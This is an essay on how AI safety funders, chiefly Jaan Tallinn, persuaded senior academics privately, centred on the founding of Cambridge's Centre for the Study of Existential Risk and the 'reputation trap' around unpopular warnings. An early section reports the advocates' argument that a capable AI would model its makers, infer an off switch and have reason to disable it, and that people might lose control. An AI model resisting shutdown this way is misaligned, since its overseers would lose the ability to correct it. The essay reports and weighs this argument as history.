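# One-on-one persuasion of senior academics by AI safety funders and advocates

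## The funders, the advocates and the scientists they wanted to persuade

From about 2009, a small number of donors and campaigners tried to convince eminent scientists that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. They did much of this privately, one person at a time, in taxis, at college dinners and on visits, and later on calls that organisers set up. The funders gave money to work on AI risk and often argued for it in person too, as did advocates who did not necessarily have money to give. They most wanted to reach senior academics, meaning established professors or scientists of similar standing who are influential in their field. The best known of the funders is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build the internet-calling service Skype.

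### The claim

The funders and advocates argued that a machine more capable than humans might pursue goals that nobody meant it to have, and that it might become that capable quickly by improving itself.

Programmers give an AI system a goal, and a capable system will find ways of reaching it that they did not foresee, some of which may be disastrous for people. Writing in 2015 for Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, Tallinn followed the computer scientist Stuart Russell in describing the worry as one about competence rather than malice, since a system might be very good at steering the world towards something that people do not exactly want. He also explained why engineers could not count on correcting the fault in a later version, as they usually do with technology. A system able to model its makers would work out that they have an off switch. It cannot reach its goal once it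 is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, and this is true of almost any goal.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described rapid self-improvement by machines, which he called an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises his idea that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. This matters to the argument mainly because it removes the time in which people might notice a mistake, but the worry about machines' goals does not depend on it. Tallinn said in 2018 that he had come to give some weight to a slower and messier course of events, in which machines match or surpass humans without understanding their own workings, and people lose control simply because they are no longer the best planners on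 the planet. In April 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he said that AI may stop needing humans at all once it can build its own infrastructure.

A few terms recur in these debates. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking, so a program that excels only at chess doesn't qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Asteroids pose one, and advocates say that AI does too. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. (Around 2010 the usual phrase was "friendly AI".) AI safety is broader and covers research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from AI systems, though the people described here were thinking of very capable systems. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will match human abilities. A professor could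 accept the whole argument and still see no urgency if their timeline ran to centuries.

### How Tallinn came to believe it

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia and studied physics at the University of Tartu. He made computer games for a decade, then worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa and later Skype. He sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile from the winter of 2018, reports that he was then looking for something to do and came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist in California. Yudkowsky predicted in it that the arrival of superintelligence would end human civilisation in less than thirty years. He had written more than a thousand articles and blog posts. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, sort them by date and format them for his phone, and spent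 most of a year reading them. Tallinn recalled on Manifold that the program also cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky had stopped replying.

Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky, introducing himself as one of Skype's founding engineers. He agreed that preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity" and offered to help. They met in 2009 at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, near San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn wrote a cheque for $5,000 to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. By the time of the profile, Tallinn had given it more than $600,000.

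Tallinn, who would later press this case on scientists in person, had himself come to it through reading and then one four-hour conversation. In 2026 he said that after the meeting "basically I was sold", but he had already agreed with the main point in his email before it. The conversation may have turned agreement into commitment, though even that is uncertain, since he had already offered his help. It could have made little difference, because someone who had read a thousand essays and volunteered might well have given money anyway. It also seems risky to generalise from him to a professor at a dinner, who would probably have read none of those essays.

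Tallinn did look for reasons to change his mind. Early in 2011, staff of the Singularity Institute told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. The notes of that interview (Karnofsky 2011) do not name anyone he asked. The staff were trying to impress a sceptical evaluator, so their story deserves a little caution.

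### Why they wanted professors

Tallinn said in 2026 that in his early years as a funder he concentrated on supporting a few niche groups and on creating more mainstream awareness, "especially in academia". The institute's dealings with Karnofsky show why. He told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views. But he was put off because the more famous people who ought to know better mostly ignored their arguments, and the people he knew personally who seemed best placed to judge mostly disagreed. He saw no patents or commercial products, and what publications there were seemed to him to be in philosophy. The staff did not really dispute this. They said they were trying to get into academic journals, partly for the prestige, and two of their researchers were working on that.

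Karnofsky put the same doubts to Tallinn that May in a phone call, which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also joined. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is the written record of the call. Tallinn estimated the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". When Karnofsky questioned one step of the reasoning, Tallinn proposed that they spend a day or so going over all the evidence to see whether their estimates would converge. Speaking as a lifelong programmer, Tallinn also vouched for the institute's staff, an early case of lending his reputation to the argument. A year later, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* still listed a "lack of impressive endorsements" among Karnofsky's objections.

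Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had felt unqualified to judge whether the institute's ideas were important, so he had treated the lack of endorsements from relevant experts as the most important fact about it. This is a reasonable way for an outsider to handle a technical claim. It also made a professor's endorsement very valuable, because a single one could sway donors, journalists and students who would never check the argument themselves.

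By 2011, Karnofsky had seen few knockdown answers to the institute's arguments, but he recognized that this might be only because the people best able to answer them were paying no attention. The experts' silence could also mean that they had considered the arguments and found them poor. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, when GiveWell later began its own investigation of the subject, it started by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little.

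Some of the scientists had already considered the risks of advanced AI, at least briefly. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the prominent researchers Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They corresponded for several months and met in California in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions also suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. An advocate who approached a leading AI researcher later that year was therefore trying to persuade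 someone whose professional society had just considered the matter and disagreed with the advocate.

About five years later the panel's co-chair, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, described the mood of that meeting in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that the warnings came from outside AI and that researchers felt they were too alarmist. He thought a good fraction of the field had since changed its mind, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work, but also because of deep learning and heavy commercial investment. He did not mention anyone being persuaded in conversation. These developments are a serious rival explanation for any conversion from those years, since a professor who met an advocate would also have seen the progress in machine perception.

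### A subject people avoided

Opinion in the field may have been less uniform than the panel's report suggests, because scientists who did worry had reason to keep quiet. They could lose standing among colleagues who thought their view eccentric. The most direct testimony comes from David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026), the official record of a Canadian parliamentary inquiry. Krueger learned about deep learning from online lectures in 2012 and went to Montreal to study it, already concerned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He told the committee that extinction risk was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field,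 and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

Krueger is himself an advocate who has spent more than a decade arguing about the risk, often with people senior to him. The biographical note to his essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) also lists him as chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit he founded to help society confront the dangers of AI. But GiveWell, a more detached observer that declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors, noticed something similar at the time. A June 2010 post on its blog (GiveWell, 2010) called it a shame that many people laughed off serious discussion of AI's risks. Tallinn conceded on Edge that such arguments, especially in the beginning, "tend to attract cranks", which respectable scientists would almost certainly have noticed.

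By 2018 Tallinn thought things had improved a good deal, and that one could speak publicly about some version of AI safety without being cast out for it. But he thought that among people who mainly worry about looking respectable, the strangest thing one could say about AI was still that it might put people out of work. "Taboo" perhaps needs some qualification, since 25 eminent researchers discussed loss of control on the 2009 panel when the president of their own society asked them to. They offered reassurance, and the taboo seems to have been against coming away worried.

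### What a conversation can change

A professor who is impressed by an evening with an advocate may respond in any of four ways, none of which proves the others. They may come to believe that the risk is real. They may say so in public, by signing a letter or writing an article. They may help to build an institution, as two eminent Cambridge academics did with Tallinn in 2012. Or they may change what they work on.

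Someone's view of the safety argument doesn't always predict whether they will support its advocates or the research those advocates want. In 2011, Karnofsky believed much of the argument but would not endorse the Singularity Institute, which was making it. Members of the AAAI panel mostly doubted that people would lose control of AI, yet they favoured more research on verifying how complex systems behave, which is close to what a safety advocate would have asked of them. The investor Peter Thiel supplied $250,000 of the Singularity Institute's income in a single year, but Karnofsky could find no record of Thiel endorsing its specific views and, from hearing him speak, suspected that he disagreed with them.

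The four results also leave very different evidence. A signed letter has a date, an institution has founders and accounts, and anyone can compare the papers a scientist published before a conversation with those published after it. A change of belief leaves little evidence except what the person later says about it. The same is true of the reasons for the other changes. Most of the evidence about these conversations therefore consists of people's own accounts of what changed their minds or actions, often given years later.

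Memory is not very reliable about this, even for someone as open as Tallinn. According to the Popular Science profile, he found Yudkowsky's work in 2007. On Manifold he said 2008, or perhaps 2007. In his Edge essay he said he read it during a lawsuit over Skype, which was in 2009. The date itself matters little, but how a particular remark affected someone's opinion is much harder to remember than a year. Written records help but are imperfect too. The record of the May 2011 call is a paraphrase that both men edited. In the attached emails, Karnofsky asked why Tallinn's edit had dropped a statement he remembered hearing, about how important it was to prevent a sudden takeoff. Tallinn answered that he had only been trying to make the wording more precise.

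People also tend to tell the stories that worked, and accounts of conversations with scientists seldom include a count of the failures. Tallinn gave a rare estimate of this kind for billionaires in 2020, in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*. Early on he had planned to recruit wealthy people to the cause, and Thiel had warned him that there was no point. Tallinn estimated that he went on to talk to about a thousand billionaires, with very little success. Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz did take an interest, but by his account he wasn't the one who persuaded them.

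## How a taxi conversation led to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Tallinn had more success with the philosopher Huw Price than with the billionaires. In 2011 the two men shared a taxi in Copenhagen, when Price was about to take up a professorship at the University of Cambridge. By the end of 2012, they and the cosmologist Martin Rees had announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The taxi conversation is better documented than most between a funder and a senior academic, although much of the record consists of Price's own recollections.

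### From Copenhagen to Cambridge

Price had directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney, and that summer he was helping to organise a conference on the nature of time. The physics organisation FQxI scheduled the first part on a ship from Bergen and the second in Copenhagen, ending on 1 September. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price happened to share a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who was also attending the conference. The ride was therefore very probably in the last days of August or on 1 September.

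Price joked to Hebden that when he found himself in a taxi with Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, he thought he had better talk to him. He asked what Tallinn did these days, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the risk that AI poses to humanity.

Price has given slightly different versions of another remark Tallinn made. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) wrote that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer. Two months earlier, in the University of Cambridge's article announcing the centre, Price had recalled Tallinn saying that "in his pessimistic moments" he thought AI was more likely to kill him than either disease. Whichever version is right, it was Tallinn's view when he was feeling pessimistic. It is consistent with the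 "double digits" he had given Karnofsky that May.

Ten years later, CSER (2021) wrote that the two men had talked in the cab about global catastrophic risk and how much more research it needed. Price's earlier accounts, which mention only AI, are probably more accurate, since by 2021 the centre had spent years working on many risks and its staff had some reason to remember its origins as broader than AI.

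Price already knew of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who treated it as a pressing concern, least of all someone from the software business. Tallinn's commitment to doing something about it also impressed him, and the two met privately soon afterwards.

Price was on his way to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell professor of philosophy. Russell spent his last years campaigning about nuclear war, and Price noticed the parallel. He already knew Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who was then master of Trinity College, where Price was to be a fellow. Rees had long argued in public that people should pay more attention to the ways their own technology might destroy them. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles.

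Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that the three could meet, and Hebden reports that they agreed at that meeting to set up the centre. Price also took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) dates the first plans to spring 2012, at least six months after the taxi ride that began the discussions.

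A website followed in June 2012 under the name Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The public launch came in November, but the university's article described the three founders only as having come together to "propose" a centre. They did not yet have premises or long-term funding.

### What Price came to believe

In January 2013, well over a year after the taxi ride and with his name already on the project, Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been that day. But he could find no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through the arrival of machine intelligence in reasonable shape, and he thought this was itself a cause for concern.

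He based this on three claims. The first is that the level and general shape of human intelligence are accidents of biology. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits through the birth canal, uses little energy and develops from whatever earlier animals happened to have. Nothing about those limits suggests that the result is the best possible. The second is that this accidental level of intelligence is essential to people. It has stayed roughly constant for thousands of years, it explains why humans dominate their environment, and it is a large part of how they see themselves. The third is that technology is likely to provide ways around the biological limits, either through altered human minds or through machines with comparable abilities. Price compared human intelligence to a mountain on which people have always lived, looking down on every other species. If technology can reshape the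 mountain or raise higher ones, the one thing that has stayed fixed throughout human history will change.

Most of the dispute is about the third proposition, which Price spent much of the essay defending. Some critics say that nobody knows what intelligence is. He replied that one should ask what it does, which is mainly to let humans control their surroundings better than other species can, and then whether machines might do that better still. This also deals with the objection that computers are fundamentally different from minds. Even if no computer ever writes philosophy or appreciates the sublime, one might still take control of resources that people depend on.

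He gave two answers to people who pointed to AI's poor record. First, he said that the brain is a physical object that can be inspected, so anyone who understood how it works would know, at least in principle, how to do the same thing artificially. Second, he asked the sceptics how far they thought machines could get. They might say as far as a fish, or an early mammal. Either way, they had to explain what biology did next that no machine could do, and he had no idea what a plausible explanation would be.

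This is a good argument that human-level machines are possible and that their arrival would matter enormously, but a much weaker one that they are coming soon. A sceptic who cannot name the step at which machines must stop may still be right that the remaining steps will take centuries. Price said only that he saw no good reason to rule out the change on "time scales we could reasonably care about". The three propositions also don't give a probability of disaster. They support the case for a research centre, which is what Price wanted, but someone could accept all three and still think Tallinn's remark in the taxi was wildly exaggerated.

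Price's later statements suggest that he moved only part of the way towards Tallinn's view. In an interview in about 2017, the journalist Richard Sergay asked him how large the risks were. Price roughly guessed between zero and ten per cent for both synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) and AI, apparently for the current century, and added that he was a philosopher repeating what better-informed people had told him. But he now said AI was the risk that worried him most for his grandchildren. He thought synthetic biology would mostly bring benefits, with a small chance of something terrible, whereas AI seemed likely to turn out either extremely well or extremely badly.

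The encounter changed Price's working life more than his opinions. According to his curriculum vitae (2022), he was CSER's academic director from 2012 to 2018 and ran a second Cambridge centre, on AI, from 2016 to 2021. He also began to write about how science treats unpopular warnings. Price made all four of the responses a scientist might make to some degree, though he may have gone least far in belief.

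### What Rees joined

Rees already believed that technology might cause a catastrophe. He had been involved with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student, and in the 1980s with the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers. In 2003 he published *Our Final Century*, on the threats that "terror, error, and environmental disaster" posed to humanity. When io9, a science and culture website, interviewed him about the new project in 2012, he said that the odds he had given in the book, about fifty-fifty, were much the same. He was now talking about something that would significantly set back civilisation, which need not mean extinction. He had also consistently pressed Cambridge to take a larger part in "big picture" questions of policy, so Price and Tallinn were offering him a way to do something he already wanted to do.

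Price recalled telling Rees during the planning that some of the subjects they meant to study had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be neglected because of how they sounded.

Tallinn recruited Rees to the project, but there is little sign that Rees ever adopted his priorities. Rees told io9 that it would be premature to pick out one threat above the others. In *The overlooked risks that threaten our world* (Rees, 2014), he was asked for examples of the dangers he had in mind. He began with extreme climate change, moved on to cyber-attacks and people making lethal viruses at home, and mentioned machines smarter than humans last, in a single sentence. When Sergay asked him to rank the risks a few years later, he named the misuse of biology and cyber techniques in the short term, and climate change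 and the loss of species in the long term, but not AI. Elsewhere in the interview he said that nobody would call a takeover by computers impossible and that people ought to think about it, but he sided with those who thought it "rather remote in the future".

Rees's interests shaped the centre's remit. Hebden writes that under his influence it quickly took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Its scope was already broad when the centre was still a website. The founders' first statement, reprinted in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, listed biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change beside AI.

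Price had his own reasons to welcome it. He had been meeting scholars who agreed that technological risks were important and neglected but disagreed about which was worst. One Cambridge zoologist feared designer bacteria and found the worry about AI comparatively far-fetched. Price's essay defined existential risks, roughly, as catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", which excludes asteroids and volcanoes but includes both engineered viruses and AI. That definition allowed the three founders to work together without agreeing on which risk was worst. Tallinn also made a concession by paying to start a centre that would do much of its work on subjects other than AI, although he hoped those subjects would lead people to it.

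### Money and staff

Tallinn initially put in close to $200,000, according to the Popular Science profile. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in August 2013 how the founders were dividing the work. He was then a manager at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led. Price and Rees were recruiting academic advisers, dealing with the university, meeting funding bodies, writing applications and even answering the project's general email. Tallinn supplied the money, made introductions and helped to design the website. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this was a poor use of all three founders' time, and was taking over as much of the routine work as he could.

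His account is a useful check on Price's, because he had no part in the taxi ride or the dinner and little reason to romanticise the founding. It matches Price's on who the founders were and what they did, but shows how little existed after the launch. In the same update he wrote that Tallinn's gift was paying for a lecture series, workshops, public outreach and staff time for further fundraising. It also paid Oxford for a fraction of his own time. Cambridge's humanities research centre, CRASSH, agreed to act as host and provide logistical support.

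The first funding applications failed. In January 2013 the Cambridge and Oxford groups asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta led the bid with Price and Rees, and it passed two rounds before the council rejected it. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also rejected a bid. Ó hÉigeartaigh said reviewers had ranked both bids highly, but he considered the European one unlikely to succeed because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline.

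On 26 February 2014 Price, Rees and Tallinn gave a joint public lecture in Lady Mitchell Hall. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* advertised it as an outline of humanity's greatest challenge, surviving the 21st century. The centre they were presenting had no research team yet. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its executive director that October. In April 2015 Hebden wrote that the centre still wasn't really there as a physical place. Ó hÉigeartaigh told her that people were wrong to think Cambridge would simply pay for a centre because famous people were behind it.

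The money came that year, most importantly from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. The centre got its first researcher four years after the taxi conversation. According to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), it had one researcher in September 2015 and eight by the following August.

### How much of the work was on AI

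Among those early researchers, Yang Liu studied decision theory for advanced AI, which is close to what Tallinn would have wanted. Shahar Avin was classifying the ways a global catastrophe might unfold, Bonnie Wintle worked on methods for spotting new risks early, and Catherine Rhodes worked on biotechnology governance. By 2018 the centre had about twenty researchers and also studied climate change and nuclear war. The panel marking its tenth anniversary in 2021 discussed two subjects in depth, biological risk and climate change.

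AI did get a good deal of attention. In January 2015 CSER helped the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that Tallinn also co-founded, organise a private conference where leading AI researchers from companies and universities discussed the technology's effects. But much of the academic work on AI at Cambridge went to a separate institution. In December 2015 CSER announced a new centre for AI alone (*Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, 2015), which people at CSER and CRASSH had planned together. It opened in October 2016 with Price in charge and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. In the announcement, Price put its core funding at £10 million over ten years, many times what Tallinn had spent to start CSER.

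The taxi ride probably led to some of that £10 million, since Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to develop the proposal and would hardly have done so otherwise. But by 2015 AI was attracting wide interest, and a large foundation might well have paid for an AI centre at Oxford or Cambridge anyway. The new centre's purpose also differed from Tallinn's. He had wanted academics to take a particular danger seriously, while Price described the centre's purpose as making the best of AI's opportunities. Price told Sergay that possible risks were important but only part of a much broader question.

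CSER remained broad, as its founders had intended, and this led to disagreements. Posting on the EA Forum as Sean_o_h, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the centre was meant to be pluralistic and to make room for unorthodox approaches. He added that its more activist members had shaped its image outside Cambridge, although many of their colleagues were indifferent to their position or disagreed with it. He now directs a separate Cambridge programme on AI strategy, safety and governance. CSER, directed by S. M. Amadae, is one of three research centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

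### Whether the centre would have existed anyway

Tallinn was lucky that Price was unusually willing to set aside a subject's bad reputation and look at the claim. Late in 2011, around the time of these events, a physicist friend of Price's joked on Facebook about two improbable claims from Italy, that neutrinos had travelled faster than light and that someone had built a working cold fusion reactor. The friend thought the neutrino claim more credible because respectable scientists had reported it. Price preferred the reactor, which a lone engineer with a chequered past was promoting, because it would overturn less physics. They bet a dinner on it. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly fastened cable, and Price went on following cold fusion with sympathy for years while most physicists dismissed it. Another philosopher might have enjoyed the taxi ride and forgotten it, and then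 there would probably have been no Cambridge centre in 2012. Price's openness also makes his reaction poor evidence of how a typical professor would respond to Tallinn's remark.

Rees was at least as sympathetic, but that had not been enough. Nine years after he published his book, Cambridge still had no centre of this kind, even though he had since led both Trinity and the Royal Society.

Tallinn could probably have met Rees without Price's introduction. Rees was a public figure who had written a popular book on the subject, and he would quite possibly have agreed to meet a founder of Skype who wrote to him about it. The introduction still helped, because Price already knew Rees and had talked privately with Tallinn, so each could hear of the other from someone he had reason to trust. Price's work after the introduction would have been much harder to replace. He spent six years as academic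 director, and in the first year he was writing grant applications and answering the centre's email. Advocates who hope to repeat the Cambridge story should perhaps look less for someone who can make introductions than for a professor with the time and patience to build a centre.

The centre was itself a concrete project, and having one changed what Tallinn needed from Price and Rees. He had proposed to Karnofsky that they spend a day or so seeing whether their estimates of the risk would converge. Price and Rees could help him without such an exercise, and judging by what both said later, it might not have ended in agreement. If he had asked them to endorse his own estimate, he would probably have got nothing from them.

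Tallinn's seed money was small but came at the right time. Established funders turned the project down twice, and the large grants arrived only in 2015. In the meantime, his gift paid for part of an experienced manager's time and for the events that kept the centre visible. Without it, Price and Rees would have had to write every application themselves, alongside their other duties, for a centre that consisted of a website and some distinguished names. They might have found another donor, but the research councils' decisions suggest that the usual academic funders were not ready to support the centre. Of all the conditions that helped the centre, the gift is the one whose absence would most likely have left it existing only on paper.

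Cambridge's standing mattered in a different way, because a centre elsewhere would have done less for the field's reputation. In 2011, Tallinn thought that the study of existential risk lacked money, talented researchers and a reputation that would let academics bet their careers on it. He could supply the money himself, even for an institute without a university, and was already supporting one in California. Oxford already housed Bostrom's institute, and Bostrom told io9 that a successful Cambridge project might raise the total effort on humanity's long-term survival by perhaps a fifth. By 2021, Tallinn thought that the field's reputation had greatly improved, helped in part by a centre with both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title.

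## How reputation was lent to the argument and passed from one scientist to the next

Tallinn had set out to improve that reputation, and his Edge essay describes fairly frankly how he did it. He thought through other people's arguments for himself, then presented them in talks and meetings, "repackaging them in my own words" and relying on what he called his "street credibility".

### Checking, restating and vouching

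Tallinn checked arguments before lending his reputation to them. In 2018 he explained that he checks an argument the way he would check a program, by looking for a bug. He asks whether the person is relying on a loose metaphor or describing something so exactly that a machine could in principle follow it. If he can't find a bug, he gives the conclusion some probability. He did this with the arguments of the Singularity Institute, whose staff he remembered as a bunch of weird people, and the arguments seemed to hold up. He thought of his reputation as a brand he had acquired as a side effect of writing software. He attached it to certain arguments because people would not take them seriously until somebody attached a brand to them.

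Skype had given Tallinn a reputation for building things that work, but it did not make him an authority on when machines might match human abilities. His interest showed only that a practical person had examined the claim and not found it silly. That is enough to justify an hour of a professor's time, and perhaps not much more. He also risked less by lending his name than a professor would, since no committee of computer scientists decided on his grants or promotions.

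Tallinn's own example of the method is Price. In 2018, Tallinn said Price had explained in the New York Times that he had heard the arguments many times, and began to take them seriously because somebody with a reputation for being practical about software did. Price's own account was milder. He wrote that one of the things that made him curious was that Tallinn had his feet "so firmly on the ground" in the software business, but he spent most of the article on reasons of his own. He did not write that he had heard the arguments many times, or that Tallinn's standing was his reason for accepting them. In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price (2024) returned to the meeting and mentioned his interest in the ideas and Tallinn's evident commitment.

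Tallinn's account may still be more accurate than this comparison suggests. Few philosophers would tell newspaper readers that they changed their minds because a successful engineer had done so, and people are often poor judges of what made them listen. Both men's accounts at least fit the view that Price gave the claim a better hearing than before because of Tallinn's background.

The next approach went through Price, who arranged for the university's Centre for Science and Policy to invite Tallinn to give the Cambridge lecture in February 2012. Some of the centre's team worried that the topic was too "way out" for their Distinguished Lecture series, but the lecture went ahead. Price's backing as Bertrand Russell professor probably helped, though Tallinn, as a founder of Skype, would have been an attractive speaker on almost any subject.

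By that spring Price and Rees were planning to do the same thing on a larger scale. In his 2022 paper on cold fusion, Price writes that they wanted CSER to act as a "reputational counterweight". They would put the names of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters behind neglected subjects to make those subjects somewhat more respectable, and so find out which needed attention and which could safely be ignored. Cambridge would be vouching only that the subjects were worth investigating, whereas Tallinn had vouched for a conclusion in the taxi. An outsider who saw the university's name beside "existential risk" would probably not have noticed the difference.

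Even people willing to lend their reputations to the argument were careful. Tallinn said in 2018 that famous people's nervousness depends on the kind of reputation they have to protect. He admired how Rees, whom he considered a politician, balanced the craziness of the message against the impression it would make.

### Why scientists stayed away

Price thought a counterweight necessary because of what he calls a reputation trap. Once a subject has a bad name, perhaps for good reasons, a scientist who merely looks into it with an open mind loses some standing. Scientists with standing to lose therefore leave it alone, and they can do so without forming any opinion of the evidence. The people who remain have already lost theirs, and colleagues discount whatever they report. Nobody the profession trusts can then find out whether the bad name is still fair. Price adds that the trap is hard to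 escape because anyone who asks whether a subject deserves its reputation sounds like a sympathiser. He also blames words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which are easy to repeat even for people who could not judge the evidence.

*Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) retells a story by the Caltech physicist David Goodstein about his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist. In December 1993 Scaramuzzi told the physics faculty of the University of Rome that new experiments had answered the main criticisms of cold fusion. The senior professors listened politely but, as far as Goodstein could tell, left feeling only sad that so fine a scientist had not given up his obsession. Scaramuzzi's reputation didn't win them over, and it suffered because he made the claim. A professor who repeated Tallinn's argument to colleagues around 2012 ran the same risk.

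Goodstein also noticed that exclusion made the field worse. Its members felt under siege and hardly criticised one another, for fear of helping their enemies. Crackpots therefore flourished among them, which would have confirmed the field's bad reputation to any sceptic who looked.

Price accepts that reputations help science keep its standards, and that far more fringe ideas turn out wrong than right. Dismissing a good idea usually does little harm, because the truth comes out in the end. But he worries about warnings that would be proved right too late to help. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Doctors and judges both know that they will make mistakes, and they choose which kind to make more of. An emergency department treats many healthy people as possible heart patients, because sending home one person with a heart attack is so much worse than a wasted test.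 A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

A scientist could think a warning very probably false and still want somebody to study it. Suppose that a study costs c and would prevent a loss L if the warning is true. If p is the probability that the warning is true, the study is worth its cost when p × L is greater than c, so p has to exceed c/L. If the study costs £10 million and the loss is £100 billion, p has to exceed only one in 10,000. If the study has just a one per cent chance of preventing the loss, p has to exceed one in 100.

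This argument is sound but incomplete. It doesn't help anyone judge how likely a warning is to be right, and anyone who wants attention for a pet theory can claim a larger L. Whether to heed a warning also depends on what people would have to give up. In 2012 that meant a few salaries in Cambridge. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems, it included whatever people would have gained from those systems in the meantime, so the case for heeding the warning had to be correspondingly stronger.

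Price has since set a very demanding safety standard for AI. *Nature and the Machines* (2023), which he wrote with Matthew Connelly, a historian who was then CSER's director, answered an editorial in the journal Nature that had dismissed "narratives about existential risks" as fearmongering. It compared AI with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. Price and Connelly offered that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that might destroy the species. The comparison is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it would be close to unusable as a rule for permitting research, since nobody can show that a technology which doesn't exist yet is that safe.

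Price and Connelly also urged decision-makers to listen to experts, and noted that some of AI's leading scientists, though by no means all, now shared the concern. When Price was trying to draw attention to the subject in 2012, hardly any leading scientist had spoken up for it. By 2023 he could cite some who had, so it is important to know how they came to share the concern.

### Whether cold fusion helps the case

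Price's main example of a reputation trap, cold fusion, is an awkward one. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had found evidence of nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment with palladium. Many laboratories tried to repeat the result and most failed. Within a year or so, the mainstream view was that the claim was false and disreputable.

Google's name then helped cold fusion attract funding, despite a negative result. Google had quietly paid for about a dozen projects, involving some 30 researchers, to re-examine cold fusion, and in 2019 the researchers reported in Nature that they had found no evidence of it. The European Union still gave two teams almost €10 million in total, and cited Google's interest in its description of one project. ARPA-E, an American government agency for energy research, followed with about $10 million for eight projects.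 In Japan, the boiler maker Miura mentioned "a major US IT company" when it announced a partnership with Clean Planet, a cold fusion firm. Messinger and colleagues, whose account runs to January 2026, add that Tokyo's government awarded Clean Planet a billion yen (about $6.8 million) in 2025.

Google's researchers looked for cold fusion and found none, yet their search made the subject more respectable. This should make advocates of AI safety a little uncomfortable. Lending a good name evidently works whether or not the evidence is good, so the method's success with AI risk can't show that the risk is real. Much of the new money for cold fusion is paying for better tests, though, and a fair test is probably the best use of a borrowed reputation. ARPA-E wanted either an experiment that different laboratories could repeat or a decisive negative result.

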